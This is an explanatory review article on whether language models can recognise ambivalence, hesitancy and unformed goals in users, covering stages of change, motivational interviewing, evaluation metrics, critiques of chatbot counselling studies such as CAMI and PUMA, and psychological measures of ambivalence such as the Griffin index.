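# Can language models recognise ambivalence and unclear goals in their users?

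## Intents, goals and motivational states

People often ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about things they might do, from taking up exercise to writing an essay. Their messages usually make clear what they want to know, but often not whether they are keen, unwilling or torn about the activity itself. Some people have not yet worked out what they want. A good doctor or counsellor listens for these differences, because advice that helps one patient can put another off. Whether language models can detect them from text is a newer question, and discussing it requires some terms from psychology and from model testing.

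The question "How much should someone with type 2 diabetes exercise?" has a settled answer. The American Diabetes Association's guidance for clinicians, *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2025), recommends that most adults do at least 150 minutes of moderate to vigorous aerobic activity a week, spread over at least three days, with no more than two days off in a row. It also recommends two or three sessions of resistance exercise a week.

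Suppose four people send that question, word for word. The first resents having just been told by a doctor, yet again, to exercise. The second wants more energy but would hate to lose their only free hour of the evening. The third has bought shoes and starts on Monday. The fourth, newly diagnosed, typed the first question that came to mind and could not say what they want from the conversation.

All four senders should get the 150-minute figure, because they all asked for it. Only the person starting on Monday gets most of what they need from it, and a good reply to them would also include a plan for the first week and mention conditions, such as nerve damage or a history of foot ulcers, that make some kinds of exercise risky. The risk with the resentful sender is saying too much. *Assessing Readiness to Change*, a textbook chapter for clinicians, warns that cheerleading for change can damage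 rapport and build resistance. It suggests asking an open question or simply acknowledging that the patient has a lot going on. The torn sender is easy to mistake for someone who lacks information. According to the review *Behavior change*, when a helper misses the ambivalence, well-meant advice comes across as an attack on the person's freedom to choose. Asking what draws them to the idea of exercising at all would probably help more.

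The newly diagnosed sender poses a different difficulty, because asking what they would like to know does not help. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe the same problem in writing and drawing tasks, where a clarifying question fails if the user does not have the answer yet. Such a person can find out what they care about by reacting to something concrete, such as a sample week of activity next to a short note on blood sugar.

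No human or machine could tell these four people apart using that one sentence. The example is extreme, but in their 2024 study of chatbots, *Large language models can't effectively recognize users' motivation*, Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign remark that real queries from people at different stages of motivation differ little in meaning. Most of the evidence about a person's motivation has to come from what else they write.

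### The terms

The *explicit intent* of a message is what it literally asks for. The four senders have the same explicit intent. A *motivational state* is a person's attitude toward a behaviour or goal, for example resistant, ambivalent or ready to act. It is always toward something specific. Someone can be ready to give up sugar but resistant to going to the gym, so the label "ambivalent" means little unless it specifies what the person is ambivalent about.

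*Ambivalence* is holding reasons or feelings both for and against the same thing at the same time. Miller and Rollnick (2012), in *Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms*, define it in nearly the same way, as competing motivations for and against a change. The simultaneity matters. A person who opposed exercise in March and favours it in June has changed their mind, and a person with no feelings either way is indifferent. (Psychologists also have formal measures of ambivalence, which need more from a person than a chat message supplies.)

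*Hesitancy* is delay or wavering before deciding or acting, for any reason, such as ambivalence, fear of low blood sugar, or having nowhere safe to walk.

Definitions of "hesitancy" differ, and the differences have practical effects. In 2014 an advisory group of the World Health Organization defined vaccine hesitancy by behaviour, as delay or refusal although vaccines were available. WHO's *Understanding the behavioural and social drivers of vaccine uptake* (2022) redefined it as a motivational state, that of being conflicted about vaccination or opposed to it, so that researchers could measure motivation and behaviour separately. The new definition is clearer, but it groups conflicted people with opposed people, and a conversational system would need to tell them apart. In *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, González-González, Belharbi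 and colleagues (2025) wrote separate questions to draw out ambivalent, hesitant, resistant and willing answers on video, but gave ambivalence and hesitancy a single label because the two look alike in practice. Although they may look alike, a person who has nowhere safe to walk needs a different reply from one who partly does not want to go.

*Resistance* is opposition to a change, or to being pushed toward it. Miller and Rollnick no longer use the word as a technical term. They instead distinguish speech in favour of staying the same from "discord", which is friction with the helper, such as arguing or interrupting. The distinction is useful for the resentful sender, who may object to the doctor's tone rather than to exercise. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), the US government's treatment manual for counsellors, treats resistance as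 an expression of ambivalence and partly a reaction to how the counsellor has just behaved. If that is right, there is no sharp line between "resistant" and "ambivalent", and a clumsy reply can make an ambivalent person resistant.

An *unstated goal* is one the user has but has not put into words. An *unformed goal* is one the user has not yet worked out. A direct question can bring out an unstated goal but not an unformed one. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user wants an essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone. The user has to see one draft that feels too emotional and another that feels too distant before realising that the essay should be restrained but still personally revealing. An unformed goal is not a motivational state, and a person can have both at once. The newly diagnosed sender, for example, may also be torn about exercise.

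### Stages of change and motivational interviewing

Most of the labels that researchers have tried on language models come from two bodies of work in psychology. The psychologists James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente, who at first worked with people who smoked, divided behaviour change into five *stages of change*. Raihan and Cogburn, in the online medical reference StatPearls (2026), give the usual time limits and the therapist's role for each stage. The remarks about exercise in the table are invented.

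| Stage | Where the person stands | What they might say | Therapist's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precontemplation | No intention to change in the next six months | "I'm fine as I am." | Nurturing parent |
| Contemplation | Seriously considering a change but uncommitted, often for six months or more | "I know I should, but evenings are my only rest." | Socratic teacher |
| Preparation | Intends to act within 30 days | "I start on Monday." | Experienced coach |
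| Action | Has changed, for less than six months | "Six weeks of walking so far." | Consultant |
| Maintenance | Has kept the change up for more than six months | "Two years now. Holidays are the hard part." | Consultant |

The resentful, torn and Monday senders fall roughly into the first three rows. The newly diagnosed sender doesn't clearly fit any row, because the stages assume that a person has a particular change in mind. Each stage also applies to a single behaviour. StatPearls gives the example of someone who is in action for smoking, in contemplation for exercise and in precontemplation for heavy drinking. People also move back and forth between stages, so a label that was right last month, or ten messages ago, may be wrong now.

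Ambivalence is characteristic of contemplation, but the two are not the same. The time limits classify people by what they intend to do and when, whereas ambivalence concerns their reasons for and against doing it. Someone who has booked a gym induction for Monday may still dread it, so an annotator who labels every mixed feeling "contemplation" will misclassify some people.

StatPearls cites work by Velicer and colleagues that found about 40% of people in the precontemplation stage, 40% in contemplation and 20% in preparation. A chatbot that treated everyone in such a group as about to start would misjudge four in five of them. People who type a question about exercise are probably further along, though it is unclear how much further.

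*Motivational interviewing* is a counselling style that helps people resolve ambivalence by drawing out their own reasons for change. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it from the 1980s on, first for harmful use of alcohol and other drugs. In the current edition of their textbook, *Motivational Interviewing* (2023), they illustrate ambivalence with a person who wants to be more physically active and at the same time does not want to. The counsellor's role is to guide, which falls between giving instructions and merely listening.

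In motivational interviewing, *change talk* is what a client says in favour of changing, and *sustain talk* is what a client says in favour of staying as they are. "I'd love to have more energy, but I'm worn out by six" contains one of each. According to SAMHSA, they express the two sides of ambivalence. They are useful for studying ambivalence in text because a coder can mark them in a transcript, sentence by sentence, without first deciding what the client feels.

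*Motivational Interviewing*, an article on autonomy support, reports that the approach seems particularly effective with people who resist change at first and may be counterproductive with the highly motivated. Someone who has already decided to change does not need help exploring mixed feelings. A chatbot therefore cannot use the approach with everyone and still has to recognise which users are ambivalent.

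### Three things a test can measure

A tester can check whether a model can *name the state when asked* by giving it a longer conversation with the torn sender and asking whether this person is resistant, ambivalent or ready to act. This ability is the easiest to test, and the test is easy to pass, because the tester has already indicated that motivation matters and listed the possible answers.

Real users ask about a topic such as exercise without asking the model to identify their motivational state, so the model has to notice that state unprompted. This is difficult to observe, but a tester can look for the ambivalence in any reasoning the model writes before it replies, or request an open-ended summary of the conversation and check whether the ambivalence appears in it.

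Testers can check whether a model's reply *suits the user's motivational state*. A model may detect that someone is torn about exercising and still send a gym timetable. It may also reply suitably without detecting anything. For example, a chatbot that ends every message with an open question will suit the torn user by luck but irritate one who has already decided to start on Monday. A fair test of replies therefore has to keep the request the same and vary the user's motivational state.

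Related research gives good reason to keep these measurements separate. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others and reason from them. One of its benchmarks, SimpleToM, asks three matched questions about each short scenario: what a character's mental state is, what the character will do, and how to judge the behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 99.4% of the mental-state questions right, but only 28.9% of the predictions and 26.2% of the judgements. Its overall score, the average of the three, was 51.5%, which obscures the gap between them. Adding a reminder of the mental state to the prompt raised accuracy on the predictions to 63.2%. This means that much of the failure came from not using a mental state the model could identify.

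The gap may be a different size in other settings. Much stronger models are now in use, and on OpenToM, another benchmark in the same study, the gap ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 percentage points. Predicting what a character in a story will do also differs considerably from answering a person.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether models notice a state without being asked. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) had models make strategic choices that depended on what other players knew. Most did much better when the prompt listed what each player knew, even though the standard prompt contained the same information. The weakest models did not improve. Models that reason in writing before they act typically wrote such a list themselves. Knowledge is simpler to track than mixed feelings, but the design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could run the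 same conversation with and without a line stating the user's motivational state, then compare the replies.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

Most results on recognition are reported as one of three numbers. Each requires either a *ground truth*, the label against which testers score a model's answer, or attempts by at least two people to assign that label.

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that match the ground truth. It is misleading when one label is rare. If 25 of the 100 turns (messages or stretches of speech) in a transcript are ambivalent, a model that never answers "ambivalent" scores 75%.

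*Macro-F1* corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The model that never answers "ambivalent" has an F1 of 0 on that label. On "not ambivalent", its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.86. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.43, much lower than its accuracy of 75%.

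*Kappa* measures agreement between coders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two coders might read the same 100 turns, each mark 25 as ambivalent, and agree on 80. If they had marked turns at random at those rates, both would have said "ambivalent" on 0.25 × 0.25 of the turns and "not ambivalent" on 0.75 × 0.75, so chance agreement is 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. The coders agree less on the ambivalent turns than the 80% suggests. Both marked 15 turns as ambivalent, and each marked another 10 that the other did not, so they agree on 15 of the 35 turns that either marked.

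Agreement values in this range are normal for the subject. González-González and colleagues had three trained annotators label a small sample of videos, and measured their agreement with a version of kappa for more than two coders. They report 0.65 on whether a video contained any ambivalence or hesitancy, and 0.41 on which frames showed it.

Low agreement between coders also limits what we can conclude from a model's score. If we treat one of the two imaginary coders as the ground truth and score the other as if they were a model, the second coder gets 80% accuracy, five points more than the model that never answers "ambivalent". The gap in macro-F1 is much larger (0.73 against 0.43), so a benchmark that reports only accuracy could barely distinguish a trained coder from a model that recognises no ambivalent turns.

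## Stages of change, and whether chatbots notice the early ones

*The potential and limitations of large language models* (Bak and Chin, 2024) started research on how language-model chatbots handle motivation. Bak and Chin graded the advice chatbots gave to people at each stage of change and judged from it whether the chatbot had recognised the stage, rather than scoring chatbots on naming the person's state.

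The study tested ChatGPT, Google Bard (the forerunner of Gemini) and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. It used 25 scenarios, one for each combination of five health topics and five stages. The University of Illinois News Bureau lists the topics as physical activity, diet, mental health, cancer screening and diagnosis, and a mixed group that included sexually transmitted disease and substance dependency. The findings about each stage therefore rest on five scenarios.

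### The processes of change

Bak and Chin graded the replies on relevance and on completeness, meaning how many of the *processes of change* they covered. These processes are what a person does to move to the next stage. *A Study on the Construction and Validation of Pathways to Sustainable Participation*, which applies the stage model to older people's outdoor activities, counts ten processes, which involve a mixture of thinking, feeling and doing.

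The table explains seven of them, with invented examples for someone who rarely exercises. The last column is based on the News Bureau's account and the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *New study shows LLMs respond differently based on user’s motivation* (2024).

| Process | Example | What the chatbots gave |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness raising | Learning what sitting all day does to blood sugar | Largely missing for resistant users |
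| Dramatic relief | Feeling alarmed, or hopeful, about one's health | Largely missing for resistant users |
| Environmental re-evaluation | Seeing how one's habits affect the family | Largely missing for resistant users |
| Counterconditioning | Walking after dinner instead of watching television | Present for users already changing |
| Helping relationships | Asking a friend to come along | Present for users already changing |
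| Reinforcement management | Buying oneself a treat after a full week | Missing for users already changing |
| Stimulus control | Moving the television out of the bedroom | Missing for users already changing |

The chatbots gave people in the preparation stage enough information to move on to action. Their replies to people in the action and maintenance stages were good enough, though they covered only some of the processes of change. For people in precontemplation and contemplation, the chatbots covered about 20–30% of the processes, and Bak and Chin judged the information irrelevant. For example, a person who resists exercise might get details about joining a gym.

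Bak and Chin conclude that chatbots identify the motivation of people with established goals but not of people who are hesitant or ambivalent. Their grades don't quite establish either half of this. A chatbot that assumed every user was ready to act and always sent a plan would produce the same pattern of grades without recognising anything. It would do very well in preparation, fairly well in action and maintenance, where some of the same advice still applies, and badly in the two early stages. A chatbot that noticed a user was torn but sent the plan anyway would get the same grades.

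The grading also depends on assumptions about what a resistant person needs. Bak's example is someone with diabetes who resists giving up a sedentary life after a doctor has advised exercise. Bak wants the chatbot to raise this person's awareness, engage their emotions and point out how their habits affect others. That seems right for someone who has never heard why exercise matters. The resentful sender from the previous section has already heard it several times, and *Assessing Readiness to Change* would have the helper ask an open question instead. A reply that consists of one good question covers few processes, so a reply with low coverage can still be good.

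ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the other two in 2023, so the results may not hold for current models. The original test is also hard to repeat because commercial models keep changing. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) makes this point about studies of such models, but still treats the trouble with ambivalent users as established and offers its own model, CounselLLM, as a remedy.

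There is some evidence that a chatbot can respond to people in the early stages without simply telling them to act. *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth* sorted a chatbot's replies by the stage the user seemed to be in, and counted 176 replies under contemplation and 42 under preparation. In the contemplation replies, the chatbot mostly asked about the user's decision, suggested information or techniques, and weighed up the factors involved. But the researchers inferred the users' stages from the chatbot's replies, so the counts cannot show whether the replies suited the users.

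### Why chatbots might miss the early stages

Chin's explanation, as the News Bureau reports it, begins with the point from the previous section that users' queries differ little in meaning between stages. Chin also says that models learn in training to represent the relevance of a user's language, but do not understand the difference between someone who is thinking about a change and someone who intends to act.

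The premises are hard to reconcile. If queries carried no trace of the user's stage, no reader could identify it, and missing it would not be a flaw in the models. It would also be odd for chatbots to recognise preparation but miss contemplation, since the queries would look the same in both stages. The hypothetical chatbot that sends everyone a plan could still produce this pattern, because it doesn't need to tell the queries apart.

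For bare questions, the premise about users is surely right, as with the four people who sent the same question about exercise and diabetes. But Bak and Chin's scenarios were meant to represent particular stages, and the researchers validated them. Chin's own example of a message that models fail to understand includes the words "I have intentions but I'm not ready to start action", which plainly differs in meaning from "I start on Monday". If a chatbot sends the same reply to both, the wording doesn't explain the failure. This example doesn't show how often real users describe their readiness so clearly.

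In later work, Chin plans to teach models to use people's search patterns and social circumstances as well as linguistic cues, which could help when the message itself contains no clues to their stage of change.

The premise about models is weaker. "Relevance" describes what a search engine looks for, but a language model learns by predicting text. A hesitant sentence tends to continue differently from a determined one, so a model can predict better by tracking the difference. A more ordinary explanation of Bak and Chin's results is that the chatbots had learned to be helpful by answering the question and adding some steps to take. Several groups have since tested whether models can recognise a person's stage of change by asking them directly.

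### Asking for the stage directly

Researchers were labelling stages of change in conversations before chatbots became popular. *A Dialogue Annotation Scheme for Weight Management Chat using the Trans-Theoretical Model* (2018) assigned stages based on the goals people described in a chat. Participants were told to play someone who wanted to change, so the data contain nobody in precontemplation, and a model trained on them would have no examples of resistant users.

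In *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) wanted to build simulated clients for counsellors to practise on, so they needed to know how clients move between stages of change. They had GPT-4 label what clients said as precontemplation, contemplation or preparation in 86 sessions from AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed counselling demonstrations played by actors. Two annotators then reviewed these labels together and agreed on final labels, which matched GPT-4's 87.31% of the time.

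This GPT-4 was only slightly newer than the chatbots Bak and Chin tested, so the result counts against the idea that such models could not represent the difference between thinking about a change and planning one. The figure is probably too high, though. The annotators reviewed GPT-4's labels instead of labelling the transcripts from scratch, and it is easy to accept a label that looks plausible. They also worked together, so there is no kappa and no way of knowing how often two people working separately would have agreed. The prompt asked GPT-4 to read the entire conversation, which could be a complete session, so it could use a client's later remarks to interpret earlier ones. A chatbot in the middle of a conversation cannot do this.

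The same group reached higher figures with CAMI, a program that acts as a counsellor and infers the client's stage before each reply. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program inferred the right stage 93.32% of the time with GPT-4o and 88.56% with Llama-3.1 70B. A second language model simulated each client from a profile, and the client moved from precontemplation to contemplation only when the counsellor mentioned that client's particular reason for changing.

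Simulation provides ground truth, because the program that runs the client specifies its stage. It also makes the task easier, because the model playing the client is told the stage and is likely to make it evident in what the client says. In the GPT-4o condition, GPT-4o also played the client, so it was in effect reading its own writing.

Simulated clients can also be too easy to persuade. In the earlier client-simulation study, when the model playing the client was given only the problem behaviour, every client became motivated within 20 turns, compared with 48% of clients in the acted sessions. Yang and colleagues' improved simulator lowered the figure to 69%. The clients in the CAMI study were more convincing. Three of the co-authors, two of them with strong counselling expertise, rated the clients' realism at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for the acted clients in good sessions.

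CAMI's prompt instructs the model to assume precontemplation if the conversation does not clearly indicate a stage. This default would have worked well with the simulated clients. CAMI on GPT-4o increased the client's motivation in 53.1% of its 190 sessions, so in almost half of them the client probably never left precontemplation.

Stage inference seems to have improved the counselling very little, although Yang and colleagues credit it with a significant improvement. Their program succeeded in 37.9% of sessions without stage inference or a method for finding topics that mattered to the client. Adding stage inference raised this to 38.4%, a difference of one session in 190. With Llama the gain was also one session. Nearly all of the improvement to 53.1% came from the search for topics.

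### The same stages on acted sessions

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built another counselling program, PUMA, and tested how well it and two other methods recognised stages in the sessions behind CAMI's 38 client profiles. Each turn already had a label for one of the three stages. Setting aside part of the material for warm-up left 427 turns to score. The models had about 8 billion parameters, making them much smaller than GPT-4o.

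| Method | Text | Source of the right label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with stage definitions | 86 acted sessions | Two people reviewing GPT-4's labels | 87.3% |
| CAMI on GPT-4o | Simulated clients | The simulator | 93.3% |
| CAMI on Llama-3.1 70B | Simulated clients | The simulator | 88.6% |
| CAMI on a small model | 427 turns from CAMI's sessions | Existing labels | 50.4% |
| Long prompt on a small model | The same 427 turns | Existing labels | 66.7% |
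| PUMA on a small model | The same 427 turns | Existing labels | 68.9% |

The long prompt is the simplest method. It gives the model the conversation so far and a one-sentence definition of each stage, and asks for the current stage and the next one. It did much better than CAMI, which had scored around 90% in its own study.

The smaller model must explain some of CAMI's drop, and the default to precontemplation probably explains some too. Yang and colleagues chose the 38 profiles from sessions in which a human counsellor successfully motivated the client, and PUMA's default settings reserve half the material for warm-up. If the test turns come mostly from the later parts of successful sessions, few of them will show precontemplation, and a method that defaults to that answer will often be wrong.

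Unfortunately, Luo and colleagues do not report a majority-class baseline, the accuracy of a method that always gives the most common label. If 55% of the test turns were contemplation, for example, a program that always answered "contemplation" would beat CAMI, and at 70% it would beat all three methods. The accuracy figure also pools the three stages, so we cannot tell whether the models miss contemplation in particular, where one would expect to find most of the ambivalent clients.

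The correct labels are probably based on the GPT-4 annotation described above, since the same group produced both sets of sessions from AnnoMI and used the same three stages. If so, a model's score on the 427 turns partly measures how much it agrees with GPT-4.

### Carrying a belief from turn to turn

Unlike the long prompt, PUMA keeps a *belief* about the client, which here means a probability for each stage. Before each message, it predicts the client's likely stage from the previous belief and what the counsellor just did. It then uses the message to correct that prediction. A client who has spent ten minutes wavering and then says "yeah" is probably still wavering, although the word alone would fit any stage.

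Luo and colleagues derive the correction from the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience about how organisms avoid being surprised by what they observe. Write $\tilde{p}(s)$ for the expected probability of stage $s$, and $p(o \mid s)$ for the probability that a person at stage $s$ would write the message $o$. The new belief $q(s)$ is the one that minimises

$$F(q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,\tilde{p}(s)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\log p(o \mid s)\big]$$

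The first term grows as the new belief moves away from the expectation ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). The second grows when the belief favours stages at which the message would be unlikely. To see what the minimum is, rewrite the same quantity as

$$F(q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \log p(o)$$

The last part does not depend on $q$, and the distance reaches its minimum, zero, when $q(s)$ equals $p(s \mid o)$. So with only three stages, the method reduces to Bayes' rule, in which the expected probability of each stage is multiplied by the probability of the message at that stage, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

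Suppose PUMA expects the torn exerciser to be in contemplation, and the exerciser writes "I could try a short walk on Sunday." With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

| | Precontemplation | Contemplation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected before the message | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Probability of such a message at this stage | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| New belief by Bayes' rule | 6% | 56% | 38% |
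| New belief by PUMA's weighted average | 13.5% | 40.5% | 46% |

The last row is there because the program does not apply Bayes' rule. PUMA has no trained model of how people at each stage write. It consists of fixed prompts, one of which tells a language model to perform "Incremental Bayesian Belief Updating" and return its answer in a set format. The program then takes an average that gives 65% weight to its reading of the message and 35% to the expectation carried over from the previous turn. In this example, the average moves the exerciser to preparation, whereas Bayes' rule would leave them in contemplation.

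Another setting lowers PUMA's confidence in its reading of a message when the message is short or contains a hedge. This is sensible for short messages, but a hedge may be the best evidence of ambivalence in a message, and it makes PUMA learn less from that message.

The difference between 66.7% and 68.9% is weak evidence that the belief helps. It amounts to about nine of the 427 turns, and each figure has a sampling error of roughly 2.2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. PUMA's prompt also differs from the other in including rules for borderline cases, which may explain more of the gap than the belief does. Under these rules, reluctant acknowledgement of a problem counts as contemplation, tentative planning counts as preparation, and a brief answer keeps the previous stage. Luo and colleagues tested PUMA with parts removed, but they compared its effect on simulated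 clients, not its accuracy in naming stages.

PUMA was slightly better at predicting the client's next stage (71.7%) than at recognising the current one, which is less surprising given how rarely the label changes. Yang and colleagues never saw a client in AnnoMI fall back from contemplation to precontemplation. If the labels only move forward through three stages, each client changes stage at most twice, which makes no more than 76 changes for 38 clients. A forecaster who knew the current label and always predicted "no change" would be right about 80% of the time or more. The comparison is not quite fair, because PUMA has to infer the current label, but 71.7% is not clear evidence that it can predict when a client will change stage.

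The accuracy of these predictions rose from 61.3% in the first three scored turns to 75.7% after the tenth. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating evidence, which is plausible, though the labels for later turns may simply be easier to predict. The lower figure is probably more relevant to an ordinary chatbot, because many people send only a message or two, whereas PUMA had already seen the warm-up material before the first scored turn.

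### The second dataset

Luo and colleagues also tested PUMA on AnnoMI itself, where each client utterance is labelled as change talk, sustain talk or neutral. They did not convert these labels into stages of change, and changed only the method's list of possible answers. The results therefore show accuracy at classifying client talk, not stages of change. With the long prompt, Qwen3-8B was right on 46.3% of turns and Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, on 60.2%. With PUMA, Qwen3-8B was right on 63.9%.

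The two sets of labels measure different things. A client in contemplation can voice change talk, sustain talk and a neutral remark within a minute, and their stage should stay the same. The 63.9% therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 68.9% on stages.

This test has 2,382 scored turns, taken from the second half of each of 133 sessions, so chance affects its results less than those of the stage test. PUMA's 17.6-point lead over the long prompt on the same small model is too large to be luck. This test also has no majority-class baseline. Clients spend much of any session giving facts and short acknowledgements, so always answering "neutral" might score fairly well.

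The test is limited evidence that the method transfers to new material. AnnoMI's sessions are performances, although Luo and colleagues describe them as real counselling, and CAMI's 38 profiles come from the same collection. The second test changes the labels and adds sessions, but the clients, counsellors and style of conversation are partly the same.

PUMA's largest gains are in a third test, where it counselled simulated clients who all began in precontemplation. With one small model, it brought 75.9% of them to preparation, against 52.0% for the best rival. Without its belief about the client, it reached 62.1%. The percentages fit a group of 29 clients, which would mean that four more reached preparation when PUMA used its belief. The simulated clients enter contemplation once the counsellor has said things close enough in meaning to 30% of the beliefs, motives and acceptable plans in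 their profile. A counsellor that raises many topics will therefore do well with them, whether or not it can tell who is ambivalent. Luo and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence of clinical effectiveness.

### Are there stages to recognise?

All of these accuracy figures rest on the assumption that stages exist and that each person is in one of them. Critics of the model, including the psychologist Robert West in 2005, object that the stages divide a continuum arbitrarily. For example, the usual time limits place a person who intends to take up exercise in 29 days in preparation, but one who intends to do so in 31 days in contemplation, along with people who have been putting it off for half a year. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* notes another criticism, that progress through the stages may not correspond to any change in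 behaviour.

The case for the model is that people at different stages need different kinds of help, which researchers can check. *Health marketing and behavioral change* summarises four features that Weinstein and colleagues proposed in 1998 for stage theories: defined stages, an order to them, common obstacles for people at the same stage, and different obstacles for people at different stages. If the obstacles changed noticeably around the 30-day line, the line would be justified, however arbitrary it looks, but if they changed gradually from the most reluctant person to the most eager, stages would be only a convenient way to talk about readiness.

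*Alter egos alter engagement*, a study of what people disclose to chatbots, is more favourable to the stages-of-change model. It cites computational work that supports sorting people into the stages, and digital programs based on the model that succeeded in changing behaviour. The programs' success does not settle the argument, though, because dividing people roughly by readiness could improve the advice they get even if the exact divisions meant nothing.

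A counsellor can leave open whether a client is at the end of one stage or the beginning of the next, but an annotator has to decide, and studies have drawn the boundaries between stages differently. *Argument-based human–AI collaboration for supporting behavior change to improve health* defines precontemplation as having no intention to act within three months, half the usual period. The weight-management scheme describes people in contemplation as already planning to change. The definition in Yang and colleagues' GPT-4 prompt has no time limits and depends on whether the client acknowledges a problem. *MASC* (2026), a system for simulating counselling clients, has a model label stages using definitions nearly identical in wording to Yang and colleagues'.

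These differences affect how ordinary remarks are labelled. Under Yang and colleagues' definitions, "I know I should walk more, and I could try Sundays" is most likely contemplation, since the speaker acknowledges the problem and discusses changing without committing to anything. PUMA's prompt lists "could" and "should" as signs of tentative planning, which it counts as preparation. Under the time limits, the label depends on how soon the speaker plans to start. Careful annotators following different instructions could therefore disagree, and any label a model gave would then be wrong under at least one set of instructions.

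Part of the remedy is to score errors by their size. Accuracy penalises a model equally for confusing contemplation with preparation and for confusing precontemplation with preparation. The first mistake may only reflect a disagreement about where to draw a line, but the second could mean sending a training plan to someone who has just explained that they do not want one. Weighted kappa, which counts distant disagreements more heavily than near ones, would separate the two, and it makes sense whether the stages are real or just points along a scale.

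Researchers can also avoid interpreting transcripts and ask the people themselves. *Alter egos alter engagement* gave its participants a readiness questionnaire that yields both a stage and a continuous score:

$$\text{readiness} = C + A - PC$$

Here $C$, $A$ and $PC$ are the person's scores on statements typical of contemplation, action and precontemplation. A continuous score needs no cut-off, so the thirtieth day no longer matters. But it has a serious drawback for recognising ambivalence, because subtracting $PC$ removes the conflict between the two sides, which a test of ambivalence would have to measure. Suppose one person scores 8 on contemplation, 2 on action and 4 on precontemplation, and another scores 3, 4 and 1. Both have a readiness of 6, although the first agrees fairly strongly with statements on both sides, and the second has few reservations and has already begun to act.

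## What ambivalence is and how psychologists measure it

Any single scale from "against" to "for" has the same drawback as the readiness score. The torn exerciser will probably mark a point near the middle, because their reasons on each side cancel out. Someone who has never thought about exercise will mark the same point.

Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, showed this with robots and staplers. They asked 45 people, mostly students, to rate both on a nine-point scale from negative to positive. The average ratings were mildly positive and almost identical, 5.89 for robots and 5.80 for staplers. But when the participants rated how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt, the average was 5.70 for robots and only 2.99 for staplers.

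A favourable rating can hide ambivalence too. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* (Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of 796 pictures, mostly of food, from 3,232 people. On a slider from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), sweets averaged 66 and fruit 71, a difference that could be due to chance. When people rated only the negative side, sweets scored 40 and fruit 26, and people also reported more conflict about the sweets.

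The usual remedy is to ask people for two ratings: how positive their view of exercise is if they consider only its good aspects ($P$), and how negative it is if they consider only its bad aspects ($N$). A torn person gives two high ratings and an indifferent person two low ones. In *The path of ambivalence*, participants could also give both ratings at once, on a grid.

### The Griffin index

Researchers often want a single number for how ambivalent someone is. The formula they use most comes from the psychologists Thompson, Zanna and Griffin, who proposed it in 1995, and is known as the Griffin index:

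$$A = \frac{P + N}{2} - |P - N|$$

The first term is the average strength of the two sides, and the second subtracts the gap between them. The score is high only when both sides are strong and about equal.

*Ambivalence and Interpersonal Liking* used the index for attitudes to free speech and had people answer each question on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Someone torn about exercise who rates both sides 4 would score 4 − 0 = 4, while an indifferent person who rates both sides 1 would score 1 − 0 = 1. A keen exerciser, with $P = 4$ and $N = 1$, would score 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. A negative score means that the attitude is one-sided, and someone who hated exercise, with $P = 1$ and $N = 4$, would get the same score.

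The index has a weakness that these three cases don't reveal. A person who loves exercise but has a slight reservation, with $P = 4$ and $N = 2$, scores 3 − 2 = 1, the same as the person who doesn't care. To see why, write $S$ for the stronger of the two ratings and $W$ for the weaker:

$$A = \frac{S + W}{2} - (S - W) = \frac{3W - S}{2}$$

Each extra point on the weaker side adds 1.5 to the score, and each extra point on the stronger side subtracts 0.5. The exerciser with a reservation has one more point than the indifferent person on the weaker side and three more on the stronger, so their scores are the same.

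This happens with real ratings. Hahn and colleagues treated bread, oats and similar foods as neutral, and the average index for them was close to zero, which is the score of someone with no feelings either way on a scale that starts at 0. Yet the same foods averaged 73 for positivity and 31 for negativity. People evidently liked them but had some reservations, which the index doesn't show. *Ambivalence versus Valence* argues more generally for analysing the two ratings separately.

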